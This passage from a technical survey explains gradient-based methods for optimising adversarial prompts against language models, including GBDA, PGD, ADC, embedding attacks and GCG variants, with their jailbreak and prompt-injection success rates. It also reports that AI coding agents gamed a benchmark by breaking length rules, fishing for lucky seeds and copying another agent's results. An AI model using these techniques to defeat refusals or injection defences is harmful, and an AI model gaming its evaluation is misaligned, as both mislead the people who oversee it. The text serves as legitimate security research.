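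GBDA, by Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, treats the weights as probabilities and searches for a distribution from which to draw prompts. Each token $j$ has an adjustable score $\theta_j$. At every step, the program adds a random number $g_j$ to each score and turns the results into weights:

$$w_j = \frac{\exp((\theta_j + g_j)/T)}{\sum_{v} \exp((\theta_v + g_v)/T)}$$

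This is called Gumbel-softmax, after the distribution of the random numbers. The temperature $T$ controls how evenly the weights are spread. Suppose two tokens have scores of 2 and 1 after the random numbers are added. At a temperature of 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. At 0.1, they are more than 0.9999 and less than 0.0001. At low temperatures, the model therefore receives an input close to a real token, but the formula is still smooth enough for gradient descent.

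Guo and colleagues tested GBDA on text classifiers, with extra terms in the loss to keep the new text fluent and close in meaning to the original. The attack cut one classifier's accuracy on news stories from 95.1% to 2.5%. A low loss doesn't guarantee that every sampled text works, so the program samples texts until the classifier mislabels one or the program reaches a limit.

Forcing a chat model to write an exact string leaves much less room for error. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, point out that a low temperature makes each draw look like a real token but doesn't make the scores favour one token, so the search can end with several tokens still likely at each position. Even if the best token had a 90% probability at each of 20 positions, a draw would pick the best token at all 20 only about 12% of the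 time.

In tests by Zou and colleagues, GBDA and PEZ failed to force any exact strings. Their average losses on Vicuna were 2.9 and 2.3, compared with 0.1 for GCG. With a separate suffix for each harmful instruction, GBDA succeeded on 4% of the instructions on Vicuna and PEZ on 11%, and neither succeeded on any on Llama 2.

However, GCG used far more computation in these tests. GBDA and PEZ each worked on 16 strings at once for 500 steps, which takes 8,000 forward passes and as many backward passes, while GCG used 256,000 forward passes to test its swaps. The extra computation doesn't seem to explain the whole gap, since *Claudini* (2026) gave every method the same amount and still found GBDA and PEZ far behind GCG. It also found two newer relaxations, PGD and ADC, about level with GCG.

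### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a standard way of attacking image classifiers. It takes a gradient step and, if the result violates a constraint, moves it to the nearest allowed point. Geisler and colleagues applied PGD to the token weights, which must be non-negative and sum to one.

Suppose a step leaves three tokens with weights of 0.9, 0.4 and −0.2. The nearest permitted weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0, which the program gets by subtracting 0.15 from each and replacing the negative result with zero. Many tokens drop out completely this way, whereas the softmax in GBDA can make a weight tiny but never exactly zero. In one run on Falcon, whose vocabulary has about 65,000 tokens, the search narrowed the choice to around ten per position.

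A second projection pushes the remaining weights towards a single token by lowering their Gini index, which is one minus the sum of the squared weights. The index is 0 for a single token and 0.5 for an even mixture of two. Lowering it from 0.375 to 0.18 changes weights of 0.75 and 0.25 to 0.9 and 0.1. The program introduces this projection gradually so that the search can explore widely at first.

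After each step, the program also takes the token with the largest weight at every position, measures the loss of the resulting string of real tokens, and saves the best string so far. If it finds no better string for a while, it restarts the search from the best one. It can also change the string's length by gradually adding or removing a token, which it does by adjusting how much the model can attend to that token.

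Geisler and colleagues compared the methods on 100 harmful instructions, allowing about a minute of computing time for each. On Vicuna, PGD succeeded on 87%, GCG on 83% and GBDA on 40%, judged by checking replies for refusal phrases. PGD made 28 steps per second and GCG 0.3, because each GCG step tests hundreds of strings. PGD's four-point lead over GCG could easily be due to chance, and they had used 50 of the instructions to tune PGD's settings. Its lead over GBDA is much too large to be due to chance, and they tried at least as many settings for GBDA as for PGD.

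Most of the gain over GBDA came from the choice of relaxation. Without the second projection or the changing length, PGD reached an average loss of 0.092, with a standard error of 0.014. Adding both lowered it only to 0.078. The search still had trouble with real tokens and sometimes took many steps to find a better string. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) keeps PGD's relaxation but computes the loss from several of the model's replies to the current string.

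### From many tokens to one

Forcing each position towards one token too early makes the search almost as hard as choosing real tokens from the start. Forcing it too late leaves a large rounding error. Adaptive dense-to-sparse constrained optimisation (ADC), the method of Hu and colleagues, uses the search's own progress to set the pace. After each gradient step, it keeps only the $S$ largest weights at each position and sets the rest to zero, where

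$$S = \exp(\text{number of target tokens the model currently gets wrong})$$

With 11 wrong tokens, $S$ is about 60,000, which is more than Llama 2's vocabulary, so the rule removes nothing. With three wrong, $S$ is about 20. With one wrong, it is 2.7, and since a position can't keep a fraction of a token, the program keeps three tokens at 14 of the 20 positions and two at the other six. With none wrong, $S$ is 1, which turns every position into a real token.

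Hu and colleagues tested the rule by replacing it with a fixed number of tokens per position. The table gives success rates on AdvBench's harmful instructions, as judged by a trained classifier.

| Tokens kept per position | Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 63.1% | 29.0% |
| Always 2 | 98.8% | 62.3% |
| Always 3 | 98.5% | 0.0% |
| Adaptive | 99.8% | 96.2% |

Keeping two or three tokens worked nearly as well as the adaptive rule on Vicuna, but keeping three gave no successes on Llama 2. This suggests that Llama 2 is much more sensitive to rounding errors.

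ADC also avoids softmax, because softmax makes the gradient for each token's score proportional to the token's weight. The score of a token with a weight of 0.0001 therefore hardly changes, even if that token would now be the best choice. This may help explain GBDA's failure. In ADC, a token whose weight has fallen to zero can come back at the next step.

Large steps with a lot of momentum help too. With momentum, each step also continues in the direction of earlier ones, which can take the search past a point where every small change makes the loss worse. Without momentum, ADC's success rate on Llama 2 fell from 96.2% to 4.0%. ADC also runs from 16 random starting points at once, which uses 93% as much computation as GCG at its standard settings.

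The fixed step size hinders the search near the end, when the loss is low and finer changes are needed. ADC+ therefore runs ADC from eight starting points and, if that fails, passes the best string to GCG for 100 steps. It uses at most 67% of GCG's usual computation. Hu and colleagues compared ADC, ADC+ and GCG on 574 exact strings from AdvBench.

| Model | GCG | ADC | ADC+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.3% | 32.6% | 75.4% |
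| Vicuna 7B | 90.6% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 52.4% | 92.9% | 98.4% |

On Llama 2, ADC alone did worse than GCG, but combining the two did much better than either. Apparently the continuous search is good at finding a promising region, where token swaps can then complete the search.

### Attacking the embeddings directly

Someone who has downloaded a model can feed vectors straight into it instead of real tokens. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) tested how easily this kind of access could be used to overcome refusals. They added vectors after a harmful request and optimised them to make the model open its reply affirmatively. At each step, every number in the vectors moved up or down by the same fixed amount, and the gradient's sign determined the direction. They did not limit how far the vectors could be from real embeddings.

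With vectors optimised for each request, the attack succeeded on every request for all the models tested except Vicuna, where a single free vector reached 99.4%. A request counts as a success here if any reply during the optimisation contains no refusal phrase, and in one case this way of counting raised the rate from 68.5% to 100%. By the same measure, vectors optimised on half of the requests also worked on nearly all of the other half. A separate classifier rated the replies as more toxic for most of the models, so the attack wasn't just replacing refusals with harmless text.

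Schwinn and colleagues also used the attack to look for knowledge that developers had tried to remove. One model was a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Schwinn and colleagues had GPT-4 generate 55 questions about the books, checked them by hand, and optimised vectors to make the model start its replies with openings that didn't contain the answers. The attack recovered significantly more answers than asking directly. Drawing many replies to the same question was also surprisingly effective, so the attack should be compared with repeated sampling as well as with a single direct question.

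Keeping the answers out of the targets matters because free vectors can carry far more information than tokens. Choosing one of 32,000 tokens takes about 15 bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes 65,536 bits, over 200 times as much as a string of 20 tokens. If the target had contained the answer, the optimiser could have encoded it in the vectors, and recovering it would have shown nothing about what the model remembered.

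These experiments measure what a model can produce when its input is almost unrestricted, so they can help check whether a behaviour or piece of knowledge remains in the model. The attacks are also a real risk for open models, whose users can retrain the weights as well. Schwinn and colleagues found that attacking Llama 2 through its embeddings took less computation than retraining the model to stop refusing, and worked at least as often.

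A person typing into a chat window can only give the model vectors from its embedding matrix, so almost none of the vector sequences available to an embedding attack can be produced by typing. A successful embedding attack therefore doesn't show that there is a string of the same length that would work, or that a search could find one.

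## Which later changes to the search have helped?

Since 2023, researchers have proposed dozens of changes to GCG. Some change how it picks candidates or let it reuse earlier gradients. Others reduce the computation per step, split the search into several runs or replace the token-forcing loss. Most beat GCG in the experiments that introduced them, but those experiments often ran GCG at its original settings. *Claudini* compared 33 methods with equal computation and found that tuning GCG's settings lowered the loss about as much as switching to the best untuned successor.

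### Direction before distance

GCG's gradient score mixes the direction of a replacement with its distance, so it can favour tokens that are too far away for the gradient to be reliable. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, look at direction first. For each token, their method (TAO) computes the cosine of the angle between the change in the embedding and the direction in which the loss falls fastest:

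$$\cos = \frac{-g \cdot (e' - e)}{\|g\|\,\|e' - e\|}$$

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. A cosine of 1 means the replacement points straight downhill, and 0 means it points sideways. In the earlier example with $e$ = (1, 0) and $g$ = (2, −1), this puts candidate A ahead of C.

| Candidate | Estimated change in loss | Cosine | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | 0.95 | −1 |
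| B | −1 | 0.89 | −0.75 |
| C | −6 | 0.89 | +3 |

B and C tie because they lie in the same direction from the current token, so the cosine alone doesn't show that C is too far away.

TAO keeps the 256 tokens with the highest cosines at each position, then draws replacements from them at random, favouring those with the largest estimated fall in the loss, so distance matters again in this second stage. If the filter kept only A, the program would draw the best token, but if it kept all three, the program would draw C more than 99% of the time at the published setting. The method helps only to the extent that the filter removes misleading tokens like C.

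Xu and colleagues tested this change separately from the others in their method. GCG succeeded on 55% of requests and took 702 steps on average. Drawing tokens in proportion to their scores, without the filter, left the success rate at 55%. Adding the filter raised it to 65% and reduced the average to 620 steps. All the rates in this comparison are multiples of 5%, which suggests they tested about 20 requests, so the improvement may amount to two requests.

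### Averaging over past gradients

GCG computes a new gradient at every step and discards the old one. Since each step changes only one token, the last few gradients should still contain useful information, and averaging them could reduce the noise. Zhang and Wei (2024), in *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum*, keep a running average $m$ and use it in place of the current gradient $g$ to make the lists:

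$$m \leftarrow \mu m + (1 - \mu) g$$

The method is called MAC, and it is the same as GCG when $\mu$ is 0. With $\mu$ at 0.6, the current gradient has a weight of 0.4, the previous one 0.24 and the one before that 0.144. Suppose a token's average score is −4 and a noisy gradient then gives it a score of 1. The new average is 0.6 × (−4) + 0.4 × 1 = −2, so the token can stay on the list. If $\mu$ is too high, the average mostly reflects strings that the search has already replaced.

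Zhang and Wei ran short searches of 20 steps and checked the replies for refusal phrases. With a separate suffix for each request, setting $\mu$ to 0.6 raised the success rate on Vicuna from 75.0% to 76.0%, and on Mistral, another open model, from 83.8% to 87.2%. The gain was larger for universal suffixes on Vicuna, from 38.1% to 48.6%. However, these are averages of five runs with standard deviations of 9 and 15 points, so even a gap of ten points could be due to chance.

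The baseline for the universal suffixes also differed from the original GCG. It updated the suffix after each request, using only that request's gradient, whereas Zou and colleagues sum the gradients of all the requests. Momentum lets the search take earlier requests into account, which the original GCG already does by summing. MAC might therefore improve less on the original GCG than on this baseline.

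### Making each step cheaper

Nearly all of GCG's computation goes into running the model on 512 candidates per step. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, use a much smaller draft model to discard most of the candidates first. In their main experiments the draft model was GPT-2, and the target model was Llama 2 or Vicuna. Each step works as follows:

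1. The draft model measures the loss of all 512 candidates.
2. The target model measures the loss of a small random sample, called the probe set.
3. The program compares how the two models rank the probe set and computes an agreement score $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.
4. The program keeps the $(1 - \alpha) \times 512 / R$ candidates with the lowest draft loss, where $R$ is a fixed setting, and runs the target model on them.
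5. The best candidate that the target model has measured becomes the new string.

If the probe set has $k$ candidates and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of candidate $i$, the agreement score is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{3\sum_i d_i^2}{k(k^2 - 1)}$$

Suppose the probe set has four candidates and the two models' rankings differ only in the order of the top two. The squared differences add up to 2, so $\alpha$ = 1 − 6/60 = 0.9. With $R$ at 8, the program keeps about six candidates. If the two rankings are unrelated, $\alpha$ is about 0.5 rather than zero, because it reaches zero only when one ranking is the exact reverse of the other. The program then keeps 32 candidates, although the draft model is no better than chance at choosing them.

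A poor draft model can make probe sampling less successful than GCG alone. In one comparison on Llama 2, GCG alone succeeded on 69% of requests. Adding probe sampling raised this to 85% with GPT-2 as the draft model and 91% with a cut-down Llama model, but lowered it to 57% with Google's Flan-T5.

In the main test on Llama 2, probe sampling reduced the time per step from 9.2 to 2.6 seconds. Combining it with simulated annealing, in which a search sometimes accepts a worse string, reduced the time to 1.6 seconds. Probe sampling alone also raised the success rate from 69% to 81%, as judged by checking replies for refusal phrases. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the added randomness helps the greedy search. The gain was much smaller in a separate comparison by Xu and colleagues, who had GPT-4 and then people check the replies. On Llama 2, GCG succeeded on 54% of requests, and probe sampling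 and MAC each succeeded on 56%.

*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) saves computation by removing the backward pass. It fits a linear formula that predicts the gradient from the model's activations partway through a forward pass, so the program can stop the pass there. GCG uses the predicted gradient to make its lists of replacement tokens and still measures the true loss of each candidate prompt.

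On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, GCG with predicted gradients succeeded on 50.9% of requests on Qwen2.5 3B and 19.4% on Llama 2, compared with 49.4% and 17.2% with exact gradients. These differences are within the margin of error. Predicted gradients also produced 2 to 2.4 times as many successes per second wherever the attack worked at all. The paper's much larger headline speed-up of 532% is for attacks on embeddings.

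GCG at its usual settings would gain almost nothing from this change. It tests 512 candidates per step, and a backward pass takes about twice as many operations as a forward pass, so computing the gradient is less than 1% of the work. The change is useful for searches that test far fewer candidates per step, but the formula has to be fitted again for each model and type of prompt.

In the same experiment, strings of random tokens, chosen without any search, succeeded on 8.1% of the HarmBench requests on Llama 2, nearly half of GCG's rate.

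### Many short runs

GCG follows a single string, so a poor early choice can affect the rest of the search. *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) divides the usual 500 steps among several runs. The method starts with ten runs of 30 steps, which share a starting string but differ in their random choices. It then continues the four most promising strings for 50 steps each and chooses the final string from all 14 results.

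This search was designed for universal strings, and it also changes how the program compares them. GCG uses the total loss over all the training requests, which can hide a failure on a few of them. For example, a string with losses of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 3.0 on four requests has a lower average than one with losses of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.0 (0.9 against 1.0), but it fails badly on one request. Averaging only the worst half of the losses gives 1.6 for the first string and 1.05 for the second. The new rule first discards strings that reach a low loss on too few requests, then ranks the others by a weighted combination of the two averages.

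On Llama 2, the whole procedure raised GCG's success rate on HarmBench from 43.7% to 78.7%, averaged over three runs and judged by a trained classifier. Using the new selection rule only to choose which runs to continue gave 55.0%, and using it only to choose the final string gave 65.2%. Much of the gain therefore comes from the selection rule. These figures don't show how much short runs help alone, because no version used short runs with the ordinary average loss at both stages.

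In these experiments, the prompt itself asked the model to begin its reply with the target opening, so the success rates aren't comparable with those for an optimised string alone. According to an appendix caption, the standard deviations for another model's results are placeholders still to be filled in by hand. Xiao and colleagues report that their method cut the search time from 471 to 195 minutes, but the total number of steps was the same, so it is unclear why the search was faster.

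### Changing the objective

Even a search that reaches a low token-forcing loss can fail, because the model may write the target opening and then refuse.

At first, TAO's loss includes a penalty on typical refusals that might follow the target opening. Once the model produces the opening, the penalty applies instead to whatever the model currently writes after it, which pushes the search towards a different continuation.

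This had a much larger effect than the new way of choosing tokens. In the test where direction-first selection reached 65%, adding the first stage raised the success rate to 100% and reduced the average from 620 steps to 261. The second stage reduced it to 243. However, Xu and colleagues also removed a target template that made the model acknowledge that its answer was harmful, so their comparison doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from that of removing the template.

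*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* drops the requirement for a fixed opening. Its method samples replies from the model, has a judge score each one, and searches for a string that raises the expected score:

$$\max_s \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x, s)}\,[R(y)]$$

Here $y$ is a complete reply and $R(y)$ is its score. The program can't differentiate the judge's decision directly, so it uses REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning technique. The gradient of the expected score equals the average of $R(y)$ times the gradient of $\log p(y \mid x, s)$, which the program can estimate from a few replies.

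In the earlier example of the sky, suppose the judge gives 1 to any reply that calls it green and 0 to any other. If three of ten sampled replies score 1, the program changes the string to make those three more likely, whatever their wording. The objective adapts to the model being attacked, which may be much more likely to write "It looks green today" than "Bright green". It also covers the whole reply, so a reply that calls the sky green and then retracts the claim scores 0.

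This method needs more computation, because the program has to generate and score replies as well as test candidates on them. According to *Claudini*, the original version takes roughly four times as many forward passes per step as one that chooses candidates by the ordinary loss. The sampled replies also provide little guidance if they all score zero. The original version therefore uses four deliberately chosen replies, including the model's most likely reply and a random one.

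### Comparing 33 methods with equal computation

*Claudini* tested these and other methods on the same task. Each had to find a string of 15 tokens that would make a model output ten random tokens, with no request or other instructions in the prompt. Because the targets were random, no method could exploit their meaning. Each method could use 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations per search, enough for nearly 600 steps of standard GCG on a model with seven billion weights.

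The table gives the average loss on five open models. "Tuned" means an automatic tool called Optuna tried 100 combinations of settings for that method.

| Method | Default settings | Tuned settings |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 4.43 | 3.26 |
| Probe sampling | 4.10 | not tuned |
| MAC | 3.85 | 2.74 |
| I-GCG | 3.43 | 2.51 |
| TAO, token selection only | 3.26 | 3.46 |
| I-GCG, LSGM version | 3.23 | 2.97 |
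| ADC | 4.47 | 6.03 |

These losses are almost certainly averages per target token. *Claudini* defines the loss as a sum, but its detailed algorithm takes a mean, and only a mean fits the reported values. Assigning equal probability to all of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.4 per token, or 104 summed over ten tokens. The least effective methods in the comparison scored about 14 on Llama 2, much closer to the per-token figure. A loss of 4.43 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1.2% for each target token, and a loss of 3.26 to about 3.8%, so even the better methods were usually far from making the model produce the whole target string.

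The best successor to GCG at default settings was the LSGM version of I-GCG, which changes how the program computes the gradient. Each layer of a language model adds its result to its input, so the gradient can travel back through the layer's calculations or bypass them. LSGM weakens the gradient that travels through the calculations. This lowered the average loss from 4.43 to 3.23. Tuning GCG's own settings over a hundred trials lowered it almost as much, to 3.26.

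Tuned I-GCG and tuned MAC both still did better than tuned GCG, so some of the variants are useful. But comparing a new method with GCG at its original settings makes the improvement look larger than it is, so *Claudini* recommends giving the baselines the same tuning as the new method. Small differences in the table may be due to chance, because results for the same method and model typically varied by one or two points between targets.

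Tuning can also fit one model too closely. Optuna tested settings only on Qwen2.5 7B, where tuning reduced the loss from 8.62 to 5.24 for ADC, the continuous search that gradually narrows to single tokens. On Llama 2, the same settings raised ADC's loss from 6.63 to 10.89. TAO also did slightly worse on average after tuning.

The comparison leaves out much of what some methods do in a jailbreak. Nine of the 33 have components designed to overcome refusals, and *Claudini* removed or replaced most of these components. It tested TAO without its two-stage loss, which had mattered more than its token selection in the earlier test. In the REINFORCE version of GCG, it replaced the judge with a score for each output token that matched the random target. That version's average loss was about 16, near the bottom of the ranking. Sampled replies would rarely match any of ten random tokens, so the score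 probably gave the search almost no guidance. The ranking measures how well methods force an exact string, so it can't show which works best against refusals.

### Search methods written by coding agents

*Claudini* also tested whether AI coding agents could design better searches. The main agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, running in the programming tool Claude Code. It had the code and results of the existing methods and could run experiments on a computing cluster. In each round, it used the earlier results to plan a new method, wrote it as a Python program that searched for the strings, and tested it with a fixed amount of computation.

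The agent ran 100 such experiments, moving from Qwen2.5 7B to Llama 2 7B and then Gemma 7B as progress slowed. The researchers then tested its methods on new targets and on two models it had not used. The best method averaged a loss of 1.85, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned method from earlier research. On Qwen2.5 7B, the loss was 0.27, which corresponds to a typical probability of 76% per target token.

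Most of the progress came from combining existing ideas and adjusting their settings. The best method combines ADC with a milder form of LSGM. It also sums the losses from ADC's parallel starting points instead of averaging them, so the number of starting points no longer affects the size of each step. Another agent, based on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, independently found the same combination of ADC and LSGM. The more original ideas were ways to free a stuck search, such as replacing a few tokens at random and continuing from there.

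The library of earlier methods was essential. Claude's best loss on the development targets was 0.12 with the full library, but 2.12 when it started with only GCG. In the second case, it found probe sampling on the internet and downloaded a small Qwen model to use as the draft model. Starting without the library, an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 mostly kept tuning GCG, and its best loss was 6.03.

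Some agents lowered the score without improving the search. In one run, after about 95 versions, Claude began to use longer strings than the rules allowed, look for lucky random seeds and start each search from the previous best string. The reported loss fell sharply, but the improvement didn't carry over to new targets. GPT-5.5 found a way to start from a string that already contained the target. It also looked at the solutions of a Claude agent running on the same machines and tried to build on them, so the researchers stopped that run and restarted it from an earlier point.

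The gains also varied between models. On Llama 2, the agents' best method had a loss of 4.49, worse than GCG's 4.15 at default settings and 3.05 after tuning. The difference from untuned GCG is small compared with the variation between targets, but nearly all of the Claude-designed methods in the final comparison also did worse than GCG on this model. This may be because they relied on ADC, which had also done worse than GCG at making Llama 2 output exact strings in tests by Hu and colleagues. Claude had run 44 of its 100 experiments on Llama 2, so a lack of testing on that model doesn't explain the result.

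The researchers also applied the new methods to prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model that Meta trained to ignore instructions in untrusted text. Each of 50 tests combined an ordinary request, such as rewriting an email, with text containing an injected instruction and a 20-token string optimised to make the model answer "Hacked" instead of doing the task. The best agent-designed methods succeeded in all 50 tests, compared with 82% for the best tuned method from earlier research. The agents had developed these methods on other models and with random targets, so the improvement was not specific to this task. In a separate experiment, agent-designed searches also outperformed existing ones against an open safety classifier from OpenAI.

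Forcing one common word is much easier than forcing ten random tokens, particularly when the injected text also includes a plain-English request for that word. The program passed token IDs directly to the model, so the 100% success rate applies to those exact token sequences. The rate could be lower for text on a real web page, because the tokeniser may split it differently.

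## What can optimised tokens do besides overcoming refusals?

The search can work towards any goal expressed as a differentiable score. Besides jailbreaking models, researchers have used it to change classifiers' labels, extract facts from language models, look for unexpected behaviour, test whether a model has memorised a text, and find the inputs that most strongly activate a single neuron. It has been least successful at recovering secretly planted trigger phrases, because it usually finds other strings with the same effect. In all these uses, a working string proves that the model can behave in a certain way, but not that it often does so with ordinary inputs. A failed search doesn't prove that the behaviour is impossible.

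### Changing a classifier's answer

Wallace and colleagues looked for universal triggers that would make a classifier label positive film reviews as negative. They banned words that express an opinion, since adding "amazing" to a review might change its correct label. A one-word trigger cut the classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 46%, a three-word trigger cut it to 29.1%, and a ten-word trigger cut it to 13%.

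Optimised tokens can also mislead classifiers that decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Among pairs where the second sentence did follow, putting one common negative word in front of it made one classifier label 99.43% as contradictions.

The training data explains much of this. Wallace and colleagues measured how strongly each word goes with each label, using pointwise mutual information:

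$$\text{PMI} = \log \frac{p(\text{word, label})}{p(\text{word})\,p(\text{label})}$$

Suppose a word occurs in 1% of the pairs and a third of all pairs are contradictions. If the word and the label were unrelated, they would occur together in 0.33% of pairs, and the PMI would be zero. If they occur together in 0.9%, the PMI is log 2.7, or about 1. The triggers scored very high on this measure. High-scoring words also worked without any gradient search. Each of three words associated with contradiction cut one classifier's accuracy from about 89% to below 4% on pairs where the second sentence did follow from the first. The search had revealed that the classifiers learned to rely on single words.

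Triggers were much less effective at making the classifiers mislabel contradictions. The best ones lowered accuracy on contradictions by only 8 to 19 points on average, depending on the classifier. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the classifiers judge whether one sentence follows from another partly by the words they share, and a fixed trigger can't increase that overlap for every pair.

In a third test, models had to answer questions by selecting words from a paragraph. A trigger containing "New York" made one model give that answer to 46.7% of "where" questions. Replacing only "New York" in the trigger with "Los Angeles" gave 49.2%. When the researchers shortened every question to the word "where", the original trigger worked every time, so the model was mostly selecting text that resembled a place.

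These classifiers were small by current standards, and the triggers were often conspicuous. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) shows that a search can also find triggers that work and look natural to people.

### Steering generated text

A trigger can also push a model towards a kind of text without specifying the exact words. Wallace and colleagues wrote thirty short racist statements and searched for six tokens that would make GPT-2 more likely to produce them. Of 100 samples that GPT-2 wrote after the trigger, 63 contained explicit racism. One of the six tokens named an ethnic group, but that word alone led to explicit racism in only 2% of samples. GPT-2 had not been trained to refuse and could already write racist text, so the trigger only had to make such text more likely.

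In *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*, Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024) used GCG to produce other effects in the chat version of Llama 2 7B. One string made the model return a particular web address. The search was limited to Chinese characters, and the string it found was gibberish to Chinese readers. Another string, made entirely of non-alphabetic symbols, made the model reveal its system prompt despite instructions not to, and it worked with arbitrary system prompts. Effective strings can therefore be found even within such restricted vocabularies, though individual examples don't show how often the search succeeds.

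### Drawing out facts

Researchers can test what a model learned in training by giving it a sentence with a blank to fill, such as "Obama worked as a ___". In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) argue that any one prompt gives only a lower bound on a model's knowledge, because a different wording might bring out a fact the first missed. They raised accuracy on LAMA, a benchmark of such sentences, from 31.1% to 39.6% by collecting and combining better prompts.

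Shin and colleagues used AutoPrompt to search for the wording. For each relation, such as a musician's genre, the prompt consisted of the subject's name, five or seven tokens chosen by the search, and a blank. The search maximised the probability of the correct answer over up to 1,000 known facts, none of which were in the test. BERT, an early Google model trained to fill in blanks, got 43.3% of answers right with AutoPrompt's wording, compared with 31.1% with handwritten prompts.

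| Relation | Handwritten prompt | AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|
| Person's native language | 72.2% | 82.1% |
| Musician's genre | 0.8% | 55.4% |
| Person's profession | 0.6% | 14.7% |
| Country or region of which a city is the capital | 73.9% | 40.2% |

The optimised prompt did much worse for capitals, perhaps because the search had only 310 examples of that relation. The huge gain for musical genres is hard to interpret. If most of the musicians played jazz, a prompt that made "jazz" likely after any name would score well even if BERT had no information about any of them. Shin and colleagues barred the search from using the answers as prompt tokens, but related words could have a similar effect. They acknowledge that when some answers are much more common than others, the prompts often just make the most common one more likely. The lower-bound argument assumes that the prompt adds no information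 about the answers, which isn't guaranteed for a prompt fitted to hundreds of them.

Another experiment gives better evidence that BERT had stored facts. Shin and colleagues put a sentence stating the fact before the prompt, so the answer was in the input. BERT was right 90.7% of the time. They then made the sentences false, for example by changing an actor's birthplace from Yokohama to Yorkshire, and counted the new answer as correct. BERT's accuracy fell to 56.4%, while a system trained to extract facts from text scored about 58% in both cases. Much of BERT's original score must have come from facts it had already stored.

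### Auditing for unexpected outputs

When an auditor knows what kind of failure to look for but not the exact output, ARCA can search for the prompt $s$ and the output $y$ together. Jones and colleagues express the task as:

$$\max_{s,\,y}\; \phi(s, y) + \lambda \log p(y \mid s)$$

The score $\phi$ describes the failure, for instance a French prompt with an English continuation. The second term favours outputs that the model would produce, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. If the probability of the whole output is above 0.5, every token in it also has a probability above 0.5, so a model that always picks the most likely token will write it. In practice, much lower probabilities were often enough.

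ARCA found French and German prompts that GPT-2 continued in English, while AutoPrompt found none. However, the score measured the language of each token separately. Some of the "French" prompts contained words such as "lieu" and "latitude", which are also English, and many were ungrammatical. GPT-2's switch to English is less surprising after such prompts than after proper French sentences.

Jones and colleagues had a similar problem when they looked for harmless prompts with abusive continuations. When they used a neural network to score the abuse, the search found text that scored highly but wasn't abusive. They switched to a simpler score that adds up a value for each token, and ARCA then found hundreds of prompts about celebrities that GPT-2 completed with abuse.

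The same method can reveal factual errors when the output is fixed. Jones and colleagues searched for prompts that GPT-2 would complete with the names of the 100 US senators in office in 2022. ARCA succeeded in 72% of runs and AutoPrompt in 58%. GPT-2 completed "Oklahoma Senator" with "John Cornyn", who represents Texas. A two-word fragment is weak evidence of a false belief, because senators are often listed one after another in text on the internet, and GPT-2 may have been continuing such a list. The auditor still has to check whether the model makes the same error when asked a normal question. Jones and colleagues also point out that a search that finds no failures doesn't prove that a model has none.

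### Testing for memorised text

A model will repeat almost any text if the prompt contains it, so finding a prompt that produces a text doesn't prove that the model has memorised it. The usual test is to give the model the beginning of the text and see whether it reproduces the rest word for word, but a developer can make a model fail this test without removing the text from its weights.

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, ask instead how short a prompt can be and still produce the text exactly. Their adversarial compression ratio is

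$$\text{ACR} = \frac{\text{number of tokens in the text}}{\text{number of tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it}}$$

They count a text from the training data as memorised if the ratio is above 1. A prompt that contains the text can't have a ratio above 1, because it is at least as long as the text.

Suppose a quotation has 24 tokens. The MiniPrompt program first runs GCG for up to 200 steps with a five-token prompt. If this fails, it adds five tokens and allows 240 steps. If a ten-token prompt works, it tries nine, then eight, then seven. If seven fails, the shortest prompt found has eight tokens, and the ratio of quotation length to prompt length is 24/8 = 3. If the shortest had 30 tokens, the ratio would be 0.8. GCG may miss a shorter prompt, so the true ratio could be higher, and a low ratio doesn't prove that the model hasn't memorised the text.

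Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of open models with public training data. By this measure, the version with 1.4 billion weights had memorised 47% of a set of famous quotes, and larger versions had memorised more. None of 100 strings of random tokens had a ratio above 1, but this was almost certain in advance because very few strings can be produced by a shorter prompt. The model gives only one output for each prompt, and with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are about 50,000 times as many strings of a given length as there are shorter prompts. News sentences published after the model's training were a better control, and none of them had a ratio above 1 either.

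The threshold of 1 is still too low for some texts. Schwarzschild and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase the quotes, and 11% of the paraphrases also had ratios above 1, although Pythia had presumably never seen them. Some paraphrases may have kept long stretches of the original wording. A stricter test is to compare each ratio with the one an ordinary compression program achieves on the same text, and far fewer texts pass it.

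The measure is particularly useful for checking claims that a model has forgotten something. The researchers trained a small Microsoft model, Phi-1.5, on facts about 200 invented authors and then trained it to forget 5% of them. After 16 steps, the model could no longer complete any of the answers it was meant to forget exactly, but short prompts could still produce a considerable share of them. After Llama 2 was trained to forget Harry Potter, nearly as much text from the books had a ratio above 1 as before.

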